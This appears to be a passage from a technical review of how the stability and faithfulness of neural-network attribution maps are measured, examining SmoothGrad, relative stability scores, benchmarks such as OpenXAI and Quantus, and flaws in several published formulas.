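A related criticism is that a smoothed map describes a different model. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average score, so SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a surrogate model whose score at x is the original score averaged over noisy copies of x. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues argue that smoothing through a surrogate makes explanations less faithful, and they define an "explanation gap" to measure the distortion. They analyse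 models by frequency and attribute the noise in gradient maps to the sharp transitions of ReLU networks.

In the ripple scorer, averaging with noise σ multiplies a ripple of frequency b by e^(−b²σ²/2). With σ at 0.01, a ripple of frequency 10 keeps 99.5 per cent of its height, one of frequency 100 keeps 61 per cent, and one of frequency 1,000 disappears. The surrogate therefore keeps the broad shape of the score and loses the fine detail. Its scores are still averages of the original's scores, unlike those of a retrained network, but an engineer who uses it to look for a fault that depends on a fine ripple will miss the fault.

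### What the experiments tested

Yeh and colleagues measured both properties on 50 randomly chosen images and averaged the results. They smoothed each map over 200 copies of the image, in which each pixel's value could change by up to 0.2. The table gives their results for gradient maps.

| Data and attribution | Max-sensitivity, plain | Smoothed | Infidelity, plain | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
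| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Smoothing never made either number worse, though it barely improved faithfulness on ImageNet. But the changes I in these tests were large. In the first row, each change replaced the whole digit with a noisy blank image, and in the other rows it removed square patches. An exact derivative is unlikely to predict the effect of such changes, so these tests favour smoothing. They don't show how the same maps would compare for small changes.

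When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose, so smoothing beyond a certain point made the explanation less faithful. The most faithful explanation could also be unstable. On ImageNet, the attribution computed to minimise infidelity for removed squares had an infidelity of 0.04, far below the others, but its max-sensitivity of 1.33 was the highest of all.

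They also tested whether lower infidelity helps people. They trained two networks on pictures of birds and frogs shown next to a caption. One network relied only on the picture and the other only on the caption, and 16 participants had to work out which was which from an explanation. Participants were right 47 per cent of the time with plain gradients and 50 per cent with SmoothGrad, although smoothing had cut the infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and each percentage comes from only 32 answers, so the two results differ by a single answer. Participants were right 88 per cent of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity for removing the left or right half of the image. That attribution directly addressed which half the network relied on, which smoothing did not show even though it reduced the average error.

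On MNIST, adversarial training reduced both the infidelity of gradient times input, from 2.42 to 0.36, and its max-sensitivity, from 2.32 to 0.21. Smoothing the explanations of the adversarially trained network reduced infidelity only slightly further, to 0.35, which fits Tan and Tian's claim that robust models have stable explanations without extra work. Subhash and colleagues also list adversarial retraining as a way to ease the tension between stability and faithfulness. However, infidelity is measured in squared units of the score, and it fell by a similar factor for every explainer tested, including SHAP (from 1.20 to 0.14), so part of the drop may reflect smaller changes in the robust network's score.

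Ye and Farnia tested a different kind of stability, namely whether two networks trained on separate data give similar maps for the same image. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the 500 brightest pixels in each map. They measured overlap as the number of pixels among the brightest in both maps, divided by the number among the brightest in either. Smoothing doubled the overlap from 6.1 per cent for plain gradients to 12.2 per cent, but most of the brightest pixels still differed.

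Their theorem covers a much smaller change, the replacement of a single training example. It limits how much this can change the map on average, and the limit shrinks towards zero as σ grows. Part of the reason is that heavily smoothed maps are faint. If a score always lies between −M and M, no entry of its SmoothGrad map can exceed about 0.8M/σ, so with enough noise two maps are close because both are nearly blank. The overlap figures avoid this problem because they depend only on how the pixels rank.

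### The objection from higher derivatives

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, objected that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient at all. They expanded the average in a Taylor series. The odd powers of the noise cancel, which leaves

M̂(x) ≈ M(x) + (σ²/2) Σ_j ∂²M/∂x_j² + terms in σ⁴, σ⁶ and so on

where M is the plain gradient map and j runs over the features. They saw no term here that corresponds to smoothing, and concluded that SmoothGrad is the plain map plus a series of higher derivatives.

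The series is correct for smooth scores, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the smoothing is the combined effect of all the terms. For the second entry of the ripple scorer's map at x2 = 0, with σ = 0.05, the series begins 1 − 12.5 + 78.1 − 325.5. Individual terms become very large, but the whole series adds up to 0.000004, so averaging has almost eliminated the gradient's swings.

The objection is right that a SmoothGrad map is not a cleaner picture of the derivative at x, because the map contains information about how the score curves around x. An attribution needs that information to predict the effect of larger changes.

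The expansion also requires a score with several continuous derivatives, which ReLU networks lack. Inside a linear region, every derivative beyond the first is zero, so the listed terms would make SmoothGrad equal to the plain gradient. For the score max(0, x) at x = 0.01, the plain gradient is 1, but with σ = 0.05 the SmoothGrad average is 0.58, because 42 per cent of the noisy copies fall below zero, where the gradient is 0. Seo and colleagues point out that a neural network can approximate any smooth function, but that doesn't give the network the higher derivatives the series requires.

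### When a correct explanation has to jump

The decision tree from *ExSum* illustrates a limit of smoothing. Suppose its score equals feature a when feature t is below 3, and feature b otherwise. A correct account of which feature the model used must then move all the credit from a to b between t = 2.99 and t = 3.01.

With σ = 0.05, SmoothGrad gives a 0.58 and b 0.42 at t = 2.99, and swaps the two numbers at t = 3.01. The smoothed map is much more stable than the unsmoothed one, but at t = 2.99 it gives b a large share of the credit for a score that did not depend on b. It still correctly describes the effect of random changes of size 0.05 in all the features, because 42 per cent of them take the input across the threshold. A loan applicant who wants to know which rule a lender applied needs the unsmoothed map, while an analyst who wants to know how measurement error could change the score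 needs the smoothed one.

The average gradient also misses the effect of crossing the threshold. The score is flat in t on both sides, so the derivative is zero and SmoothGrad gives t a weight of zero. Yet if a is 1 and b is 2, crossing the threshold doubles the score, and the best linear prediction for changes of size 0.05 gives t a weight of 7.8. Stein's lemma doesn't hold for a score with a jump, so the average gradient is no longer the best attribution. The simplified LIME still finds the right weight because it uses scores rather than derivatives. For trees and random forests, this is a good reason to smooth by sampling scores.

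A summary can also describe the jump instead of averaging over it. *ExSum* proposes rules that state which features they cover and the range of attributions to expect. For the tree, one rule could cover inputs with t below 3 and another could cover inputs with t above 3. Both rules would be exact, and a person could remember them.

Such rules also show how badly a single attribution can generalise. In one film review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48 for a network that classifies sentiment. A reader might conclude that words more positive than "memorable" have values between 0.48 and 1. *ExSum* reports that this is true only 3.1 per cent of the time, and that the range has to start at −0.01 to cover 90 per cent of cases. The reader may therefore draw a false conclusion about the network even if the original attribution is correct.

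### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Infidelity is only one way to measure faithfulness. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* also identifies a trade-off between the accuracy and stability of saliency maps, but it rates a map by the softmax score that the map leads to. The paper describes maps from SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients as "visually plausible but irrelevant to the score", and its own method stays close to the maximum of 1. SmoothGrad can do badly on this test and still be the best possible attribution for Gaussian changes.

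*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such disagreements can reverse a ranking. It compares infidelity with two tests that use a selected set of features, such as the highest-ranked ones in an attribution. Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the selected features remain, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected features are deleted, so a large drop is good. The paper proves that any two of these three measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

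Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree. Suppose the score is the larger of 0.5 × x1 and min(x2, x3), and all three features equal 1, so the score is 1. One explanation selects x1 and another selects x2.

| Selected feature | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
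| x2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Sufficiency ranks x1 higher because x1 alone can produce half the score, whereas comprehensiveness ranks x2 higher because removing x2 halves the score and removing x1 leaves it unchanged. Both rankings accurately describe the model.

Shanklin and colleagues trace these disagreements to three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The reversal for the ripple scorer comes from the first choice alone, since both cases measure infidelity and differ only in the size of the changes. A finding that smoothing raises or lowers "faithfulness" is therefore incomplete unless these choices are stated.

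Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choices built into an explanation method have to be justified by the setting in which it is used, and they apply this to a case from American consumer law. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons. One bank proposed selecting the reasons with a version of the Shapley value that ranks possible notices of a fixed length by the average contribution of the features they list. Shanklin and colleagues found that the legal setting supports some of the choices in this procedure but leaves others open, and that the procedure's mathematical properties do not settle those.

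## Relative stability: measuring explanations against the model's own changes

The usual stability measures use only inputs and attributions. If an attribution shifts from one feature to another, max-sensitivity and the 2018 Lipschitz estimate give the same number whether or not the network switched features. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed also dividing the change in the explanation by a change in the model.

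They objected that the 2018 estimate assumes a model behaves the same way on similar inputs. That may be true of a smooth or robust model, but many models are neither. A network can give two nearly identical inputs the same label by activating different hidden units. They argued that the explanations should then differ too, because an explanation is supposed to describe what the network does.

They illustrated this with a small network of 100 hidden units trained on the circles dataset, a toy problem with two classes that form concentric rings. They made slightly altered copies of some test points. The network gave every copy the same label as its original, but the hidden representations of some copies were far from the original's and resembled those of the other class.

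The example shows that a model can process two inputs differently and still give them the same label. It includes no attributions, so we can't tell from it how much an explanation should change. The odd copies may also lie close to the decision boundary, in which case their scores would probably have revealed the difference without a look inside the network. Subhash and colleagues think representations are most useful for adversarial images, which look unchanged to a person but produce very different activations.

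### Three denominators

Write E(x) for the attribution at input x, and x′ for a slightly altered copy. Relative input stability is

RIS(x) = max over x′ of ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / max( ‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min )

The divisions inside the bars are entry by entry, so the numerator is the p-norm of the fractions by which each feature's attribution changed. Multiplying every attribution by ten therefore leaves the score unchanged, unlike the 2018 estimate, which depends on scale. The denominator does the same for the input, and its small positive floor, ε_min, prevents division by zero when the two inputs almost coincide. The score is the largest value of this ratio over copies near x that keep its predicted label. Despite the name, a higher score means a less stable explanation.

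Relative representation stability replaces the inputs in the denominator with R(x), the activations of a chosen hidden layer:

RRS(x) = max over x′ of ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / max( ‖(R(x) − R(x′)) / R(x)‖, ε_min )

Relative output stability uses the logits h(x), and suits people who cannot see a model's hidden layers:

ROS(x) = max over x′ of ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / max( ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, ε_min )

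The change in the logits is absolute here, not a fraction of their original values.

Suppose a small change to the input moves an attribution from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.7). The first entry falls by half and the second rises by three quarters, so the relative change, measured by Euclidean length, is √(0.5² + 0.75²), or 0.90. The stability scores for this pair of inputs depend on what else changed.

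| Compared with | Change there | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.02 | 45 |
| Representation, if it changes a lot | 0.90 | 1 |
| Representation, if it hardly changes | 0.02 | 45 |
| Logit | 0.05 | 18 |

The explanation looks very unstable relative to the change in the input. If the representation also changed by 0.90, the network may have switched from one feature to the other, and the explanation may correctly reflect that switch. If the representation changed by only 0.02, the swing more likely came from the explainer.

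### How the scores limit one another

Agarwal and colleagues derived two inequalities that link the three scores. Let L1 be the Lipschitz constant of the layers that turn the input into the representation, and let c be the relative change in the explanation. The representation moves at most L1 times as far as the input, so

c / ‖x − x′‖ ≤ L1 × c / ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖

Multiplying both sides by ‖x‖ turns the left side into RIS, provided that the relative change in a vector means the length of the change divided by the length of the vector. With the same reading of RRS, the result is

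RIS ≤ L1 × ( ‖x‖ / ‖R(x)‖ ) × RRS

The same argument for the step from the representation to the logits, with Lipschitz constant L2, gives

RRS ≤ L2 × ‖R(x)‖ × ROS

An explanation that is stable relative to the output is therefore also stable relative to the representation and the input, up to these factors, which can be large. In the worked example, the factor in the first inequality must be at least 45, because an input change of 0.02 produces a representation change of 0.90.

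The published version contains two mistakes. One is that it prints the first ratio upside down, as ‖R(x)‖ / ‖x‖. For example, a layer that halves every input leaves relative changes unaltered, so RIS and RRS are equal. But L1 and the inverted ratio are both 0.5, so the printed inequality would make RIS less than a quarter of RRS.

The other mistake is to treat entry-by-entry division as division by the length of the whole vector. Suppose two hidden units compute x1 − x2 and x1 + x2, and the input moves from (1, 0.99) to (1.01, 0.99). With entry-by-entry division, the input changes by 0.01, but the representation changes by 1 because the first unit doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. If the explanation changes by 0.90, RIS is 90 and RRS is 0.9. The correct factor for this layer is 1, so the inequality becomes 90 ≤ 0.9, which is false.

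The inequalities therefore hold for whole-vector lengths but not for the three scores as the paper defines them. Agarwal and colleagues found no violations in their experiments, where the bound on RIS was on average 233 per cent higher than the measured value. Those results are evidence about the networks they tested, but they don't fix the proof.

### The first experiments

They used three tabular datasets: German Credit (1,000 bank clients), COMPAS (18,876 defendants) and Adult (income data on 48,842 people). They trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units on each dataset. The seven explainers were plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and a control that assigned random numbers. For each combination of dataset, model and explainer, they took 100 test points, made 50 altered copies of each, and computed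 all three scores.

No explainer was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable by the representation and output scores, and Agarwal and colleagues put its average lead over the other explainers at 12.7 per cent. The size of that lead is hard to judge because they plotted the logarithms of the scores and did not say whether the percentage refers to the logarithms or to the scores. SmoothGrad also had an advantage because it averaged over noise of the same stated size, 0.05, as the noise the test added to the inputs.

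For every explainer, the median RIS was lower than the median RRS or ROS. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that RRS and ROS better capture the stability of the underlying model, but higher scores are not evidence of this. The scores have different denominators, so one can change while the others stay the same. For example, multiplying all of a network's logits by ten cuts ROS to a tenth but doesn't change the network's labels or the relative changes in its gradient maps.

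The numerator also grows with the number of features. If every attribution changes by 1 per cent, the entry-by-entry numerator is 0.01 times the square root of the number of features, which is 0.045 for a record with 20 features and 3.9 for a colour image with 150,528 values. The RIS denominator grows in the same way, so the effect tends to cancel. It does not cancel in ROS, because the number of logits does not depend on the size of the image.

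### SmoothGrad falls to near last

A few months later, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for explainers on tabular data, tested the same seven methods on more datasets. The benchmark divides by whole-vector lengths and replaces the logits in ROS with probabilities. These are the logarithms of its average scores for logistic regressions on two of the datasets, where lower is more stable:

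| Explainer | Synthetic, RIS | Synthetic, ROS | German Credit, RIS | German Credit, ROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.17 | −0.70 | −0.78 | −1.20 |
| Plain gradient | 2.49 | 0.85 | −0.01 | −0.21 |
| Gradient times input | 2.50 | 2.82 | 0.47 | 3.10 |
| LIME | 9.10 | 12.17 | 9.59 | 11.34 |
| SHAP | 9.35 | 11.69 | 10.01 | 13.88 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.69 | 11.25 | 8.87 | 10.71 |
| Random | 11.58 | 12.34 | 12.84 | 14.78 |

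SmoothGrad now scores close to the random control. Even if these are natural logarithms, its RIS on the synthetic data is about 5,000 times that of Integrated Gradients. The type of model doesn't explain the reversal, since the earlier paper also ranked SmoothGrad first by the representation and output scores for a logistic regression on the Adult data.

Sampling is the most likely cause. LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and the control all draw random numbers, unlike the three explainers at the top of the table. As with the 2018 estimate, this randomness alone can produce a very large score when the two inputs are very close together.

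SmoothGrad explained these models accurately. On the Adult data and on HELOC, a set of credit records, its agreement with the logistic regression's true coefficients was at least 0.999 out of 1 on all six of the benchmark's measures. A logistic regression's logit has the same gradient everywhere, so plain gradients of the logit would have had a stability score of zero. Their scores were not zero, which suggests that OpenXAI takes gradients of the probability. Those gradients shrink as the model becomes more certain but never change direction. If so, SmoothGrad's maps for these models differed only in overall brightness, and someone reading them for their pattern would have seen no difference.

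Conti and colleagues measure sampling noise separately by running each explainer 50 times on the same input and checking how far down the ranking neighbouring features remain clearly separated across runs. With a large enough sample, SHAP gave the same attributions to within decimal precision on two of their four datasets. SHAP's position near the bottom of the OpenXAI table may therefore reflect the number of samples more than the method.

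### Dividing by numbers close to zero

Entry-by-entry division gives the most weight to features that hardly matter. If an attribution moves from (0.999, 0.001) to (0.998, 0.002), the second entry doubles and the relative change is 1.00. That is larger than the 0.90 in the worked example, where the two features swapped ranks. Dividing by the length of the whole vector instead gives 0.0014 and 0.59, which ranks the two changes much more sensibly. The problem is worst for saliency maps, in which most pixels may have attributions close to zero.

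The original formula is undefined when an attribution or an input is exactly zero. The floor ε_min doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the combined denominator and not to each entry. The 2022 paper gives no rule for zeros, although they are common in tabular data, where a feature such as "owns a home" is either 0 or 1.

In a hidden layer, small values have the opposite effect, because they make the denominator larger. Suppose one unit stays at 2 while another, nearly inactive, goes from 0.001 to 0.011. The relative change in the representation is 10, so the explanation in the worked example gets an RRS of 0.09 and looks extremely stable. A ReLU sets inactive units to exactly zero, and Agarwal and colleagues avoided most of these zeros by reading the units before the ReLU.

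OpenXAI's whole-vector lengths solve these problems unless an entire vector is close to zero, but its use of probabilities creates a new one. Suppose a two-class network raises its top logit by 2, so that its lead grows from 10 to 12, and the attribution changes by 0.59 of its length. Dividing 0.59 by the change in the logits gives about 0.3, but dividing it by the change in the probabilities gives about 11,000, because the network was already almost certain and its probabilities barely changed.

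Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, keeps the entry-by-entry formula for RIS. By default it uses 200 altered copies and a floor of 0.000001, and it returns "not a number" if the prediction changes.

*Source code for evaluator.consistency.RIS*, published by DIDSR, a US Food and Drug Administration research division that works on imaging and software, handles small numbers differently. When an entry is below 0.00001, the code divides by 0.00001 instead. This avoids division by zero but mishandles negative values. If an entry of −0.5 changes by 0.01, the code computes a relative change of 1,000 instead of 0.02.

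The same code reports the logarithm of the worst ratio, and returns 0 if no altered copy keeps its label. A result of 0 means a ratio of 1, which is better than the 45 in the worked example (a logarithm of 3.8), so an image that could not be tested looks like a fairly good result. By default the code makes the copies by rotating the image, then compares the heatmaps pixel by pixel without rotating them back, so a heatmap that correctly follows the object counts as changed.

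### Which layer counts as the representation

The ripple scorer's representation score depends on how the network computes the ripple. When x2 moves from 0 to 0.0157 with x1 at 1, the gradient goes from (1, 1) to (1, 0), a change of 0.71 times its original length. If the hidden units hold x1 and sin(100 x2), the representation goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), and the score for this pair of inputs is 0.71. If they hold x1 and 0.01 sin(100 x2), the representation goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.01), and the score is 71, although both networks compute the same function. Entry-by-entry division is undefined for both networks because the second unit starts at zero.

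Agarwal and colleagues' choice of layer also fits poorly with their argument. Before the ReLU, the first hidden layer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, Wx + b. The change in the representation is then W(x − x′), a linear transformation of the change in the input. A unit that switches on crosses zero smoothly at this point, so the measure does not specifically register the different paths through the network that motivated it. For the logistic regression, they used the logits, the layer just before the softmax. OpenXAI skips RRS for logistic regressions on the grounds that it is equivalent to ROS.

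In a deep network there are many layers to choose from. A tutorial for Quantus shows how much the choice matters. It explains eight ImageNet photographs with Integrated Gradients and computes the scores for the same maps with different layers:

| Measure | Average score |
|---|---|
| RRS, all layers | 30 |
| RRS, three early layers | 1,682 |
| RRS, last convolutional layer | 77,205 |
| RIS | 869,182 |
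| ROS | 78 million |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.00014 |

The choice of layer alone changes the representation score by a factor of about 2,600. This may be partly because using all layers makes the representation a much longer list, which raises its entry-by-entry change and lowers the score.

The RIS average is also misleading, because nearly all of it comes from one photograph. Its standard deviation is 2.83 times the average. For eight nonnegative scores, this ratio can reach its maximum of √8, or about 2.83, only if seven of them are zero. The ratio for RRS with all layers is 2.82, so one photograph dominates that average too.

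The maximum over altered copies of a single image is similarly sensitive to outliers. Subhash and colleagues point out that a few isolated points can determine the result even if the explanation varies smoothly everywhere else. An average over the copies is less sensitive, and random sampling can estimate it without bias.

Even with an agreed layer, RRS compares only the sizes of two changes. If the network switches from using x1 to using x2 and the explainer moves the credit from x1 to x3, the score is the same as if the credit had moved to x2. A large change in the representation also lowers the score of every explainer. Two sets of random attributions over many features typically differ by about 1.4 times the length of either one. If the representation also changes by 1.4 times its length, the random explainer scores about 1, the same as the plausible explanation in the worked example.

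### Stable maps that report very little

A constant attribution gets a perfect score of zero on all three measures, as it does on the older ones. This is more awkward for the newer measures, because Agarwal and colleagues argued that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. Their scores reduce the penalty for such a change but include none for an explanation that fails to change.

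Newer measures also fail to account for the model's own changes. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines a stability score that reaches its maximum of 1 when small random noise leaves the attribution unchanged, so a constant map gets the maximum score. The score does avoid some other difficulties. It averages over the noise instead of taking the worst case, and it allows a distance based on the angle between attributions, which ignores changes in overall brightness.

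Dividing by the size of the attribution does correct one serious distortion, as a recent comparison on ImageNet illustrates. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) tests a new explainer, ERIG, against several others. Like Integrated Gradients, ERIG follows a path from a baseline to the image. At each step it divides the change in the score among the pixels, weighting them by a softmax of the squared derivatives. A temperature setting controls how evenly it spreads the credit. IDGI, an earlier method, uses weights proportional to the squared derivatives. The table gives results for a ResNet-101 on 100 photographs with 50 altered copies each, using whole-vector lengths for RIS.

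| Explainer | Max-sensitivity | RIS |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 |
| IDGI | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 1.07 |

SmoothGrad is about five times as stable as Integrated Gradients by max-sensitivity, but less than a third as stable by RIS. Its maps were fainter, so the same absolute change was a larger fraction of them. For the same reason, ERIG's advantage over Integrated Gradients shrinks from a factor of about 8,000 by max-sensitivity to 28 by RIS. The relative figures are the better guide for anyone viewing the maps as heatmaps, because displays usually rescale brightness.

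RIS still doesn't show whether a steady map is informative. As the temperature rises, ERIG's weights become nearly equal, and every pixel receives nearly the same share of the score. Myana and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000. Instability dropped sharply at around 3 and then levelled off, so RIS alone gave no reason to avoid higher temperatures. But measures of faithfulness and object localization peaked near 3 and declined above it. They chose 3, where ERIG was about as faithful as the best alternatives, and they warn that stability alone does not guarantee faithfulness.

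In the extreme case, a map divides the score's distance from its baseline equally among the pixels, so it shows only that distance. Suppose the distance is 10 and a small alteration moves the score by 0.1. Every attribution changes by 1 per cent, so with whole-vector lengths ROS is 0.01 divided by 0.1, which is 0.1, and alterations of other sizes give the same result. The ripple scorer's exact gradient does far worse. At two points half a cycle apart, the gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1) but the scores are equal, so the denominator falls to its floor. With a floor of 0.000001, ROS is about 1.4 million. An engineer who chose an explainer by ROS would reject the correct derivatives in favour of a map that treats every pixel alike.

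## Telling an unstable explainer from an unstable model

An attribution map can change between two similar inputs for three reasons. The model may treat the inputs differently, the explainer may introduce a difference, or the metric for comparing the maps may exaggerate a harmless change. Relative stability doesn't distinguish these causes, because it only compares the size of the map's change with the size of a change in the input or the model.

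The cause of an unstable explanation is sometimes obvious. If LIME gives two different attributions for the same image, the explainer caused the difference, because the model hasn't changed. If an exactly computed gradient changes, the model's derivatives have changed. But when someone runs LIME on two slightly different texts, both the model's outputs and LIME's random samples may differ, and it takes an experiment to tell which one changed the attributions.

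### Adding noise to the model's output

Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to isolate the explainer by adding random noise to the model's output probabilities and leaving the text unchanged. They reasoned that noise in the input affects both the model and the explainer, while noise in the output affects only the explainer. They tested LIME and two ways of estimating Shapley values, using three kinds of neural network and four text datasets (two of film reviews, one of news articles and one of questions).

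For comparison, Tang and colleagues also added noise to the input, in the vectors that represent the words. As this noise grew, the ranking of words by importance changed more. Noise in the output left the ranking and the top five words unchanged, even with a variance of 1, which is very large for probabilities between 0 and 1. They concluded that the model is the more likely source of unstable explanations.

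The second result is suspiciously good, because noise of this size should have scrambled the ranking of the words. For each text, LIME deleted random words to make 200 samples and fitted a linear model to the resulting probabilities. If the noise in each probability were independent and each word were missing from half the samples, a word's weight would have a typical error of about 0.14. In a sentence of 20 words whose contributions add up to 1, the average contribution is only 0.05.

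The printed formulas suggest why it did not. They index the noise by class but not by sampled text, so every sample of a given text apparently received the same noise. If P(z) is the original probability of the predicted class c for sample z, and ε_k is the noise for class k, the altered probability is

P̃(z) = (P(z) + ε_c) / (1 + Σ_k ε_k)

If the noise is the same throughout, this shifts every probability by one constant and divides it by another. The constant term in LIME's linear model absorbs the shift, and the division rescales all the words' weights equally. Shapley values are computed from differences between probabilities, so the shift cancels. The order of the words by size of weight or Shapley value therefore cannot change, whatever the model or text.

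For example, suppose a review has a 0.9 probability of being positive, which falls to 0.5 without "love" and to 0.8 without "music". Adding 0.3 to the positive class, subtracting 0.1 from the negative class and rescaling the two to sum to 1 changes these probabilities to 1, 0.67 and 0.92. The effects of the two words shrink from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.33 and 0.08, and "love" still ranks first. If Tang and colleagues did use the same noise for every sample, their explainers could hardly have failed, so the result is no reason to blame the model.

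Tang and colleagues also offer evidence that doesn't depend on the noise. The condition number of a linear system indicates how much a relative error in the outputs can be magnified in the fitted weights. They treat anything below 30 as stable. In 500 simulations with 200 samples and 20 words, LIME's condition number always lay between 5 and 7, and for sentences of up to 40 words it was mostly below 13. This is a good argument for LIME on short texts, but reviews in their IMDB dataset average 268 words, and a linear fit becomes far more sensitive as the number of distinct words approaches the number of samples.

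### Transformations that a model ignores

A cleaner test uses a model known to ignore some transformation of its input. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) studies several such models. One is an image classifier whose output never changes when the picture shifts horizontally or vertically, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge. If a T-shirt moves three pixels to the right, its heatmap should shift with it and otherwise stay the same.

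For gradient maps this follows from the chain rule. Let T be the matrix that carries out the shift. Since s(Tx) = s(x) for every image x, differentiating both sides gives

Tᵀ g(Tx) = g(x), and therefore g(Tx) = T g(x)

because a shift only reorders pixels, and the transpose of a reordering undoes it. For such a model, any other change in the heatmap comes from the explainer.

Gradient SHAP failed the test, because its map changed visibly although the network gave both pictures exactly the same probability. The method approximates SHAP by averaging gradients between the input and randomly chosen baselines, and a random baseline doesn't move with the T-shirt. Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that several other explainers pass if the shift leaves their baseline unchanged, as it does a plain black image.

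But few models are exactly invariant. When Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on shifted pictures until shifts barely affected its output, its gradient-based maps still lost much of their symmetry. We can't tell from the test whether the explainer or the model caused this, because a score that is almost invariant can have a gradient that changes a lot.

### Comparing inputs with similar logits

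Kiourti and colleagues wanted a measure that works for any model, and proposed controlling for the model's behaviour by choosing which inputs to compare. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average Euclidean distance between the map for an image and the maps for similar images. An image counts as similar if it is close to the original and its logit for the predicted class differs from the original's by no more than a set limit. To produce such images, they trained a separate generative network on about 1,500 copies of each original.

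Kiourti and colleagues tested the measure on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of chest X-rays. On each dataset, they compared a well-trained network with a badly trained one that had made only one or two passes through the training data. The accuracies were 99.1 and about 69 per cent on MNIST, 83.9 and 56.9 on CIFAR-10, and 94.5 and 76.5 on the X-rays. The new measure ranked the explainers in the same order for both networks. An older measure, which takes the largest distance between the map for an image and the maps for nearby images in the dataset, did not, ranking Integrated Gradients last for the good CIFAR-10 network and fourth for the bad one. Kiourti and colleagues took the constant order as a sign that their measure reflects the explainer rather than the model.

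But a model can reach the same logits in different ways. The ripple scorer gives the same score at points half a cycle apart, but its gradients there differ sharply. The new measure would penalize the gradient explainer for this difference, although the change is in the model. It would also treat Dombrowski and colleagues' manipulated images as similar to the originals, because their scores stayed almost constant, even though their heatmaps changed completely.

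The limit on the logits was also loose. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately set it high, using 5 in their examples. With two classes, a drop of 5 in one logit can take the probability from 0.998 to 0.73. Their formula for training the generative network also seems to push the logits apart. As printed, with a limit of 5, the penalty is 5 for an image with the original logit and zero for an image whose logit is at least 5 lower.

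Absolute distances, like the 2018 estimate, also favour explainers that produce small values. If some explainers produce larger values than others on every network, the ranking could stay the same for that reason alone.

Scale can't be the whole explanation, since the older measure also uses absolute distances and its ranking did change. But the older measure depends on a single worst case among whichever images happen to be nearby, so it is probably noisier than an average over many generated images. A constant ranking may also be wrong, since an explainer that always returned the same map would come first for every network. SmoothGrad came second for stability in these tests but last for faithfulness, measured by how well the attributions of random sets of pixels predicted the effect of replacing them.

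### Maps that shift by a pixel

Before looking for the cause of a change in the map, it makes sense to ask whether the change matters. Ghorbani and colleagues counted how many of the 1,000 highest-rated pixels remained in the top 1,000. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) object in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that this count treats a move to the next pixel as a complete loss. If a bright vertical line one pixel wide moves one pixel to the right, the overlap falls to zero, though a viewer would hardly notice.

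Their alternative, LENS, allows for small shifts. Let S be the k highest-rated pixels in the first map and T the k highest-rated pixels in the second. Let N_w(S) be every pixel within w rows and w columns of some pixel in S. Then

overlap = |N_w(S) ∩ T| / k

With w = 0 this is the ordinary count. With w = 1, each pixel in S also covers its eight neighbours, and the shifted line scores 1. Kamath and colleagues applied Ghorbani and colleagues' attack to Integrated Gradients maps for MNIST. The ordinary overlap was near 40 per cent, but allowing a one-pixel shift raised it above 90 per cent.

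Chance accounts for some of that difference. The comparison used the top 100 of 784 pixels. If those pixels were scattered at random in two unrelated maps, about 13 per cent would overlap exactly, and about 71 per cent would match if a shift of one pixel were allowed (w = 1). For the top 1,000 pixels of a 227 by 227 ImageNet photograph, allowing a shift of three pixels raises the chance level from 2 to about 62 per cent. Real maps are not random scatters, and chance levels are lower when the top pixels form clusters, but a score of 75 per cent on ImageNet could still indicate much less agreement than it seems to.

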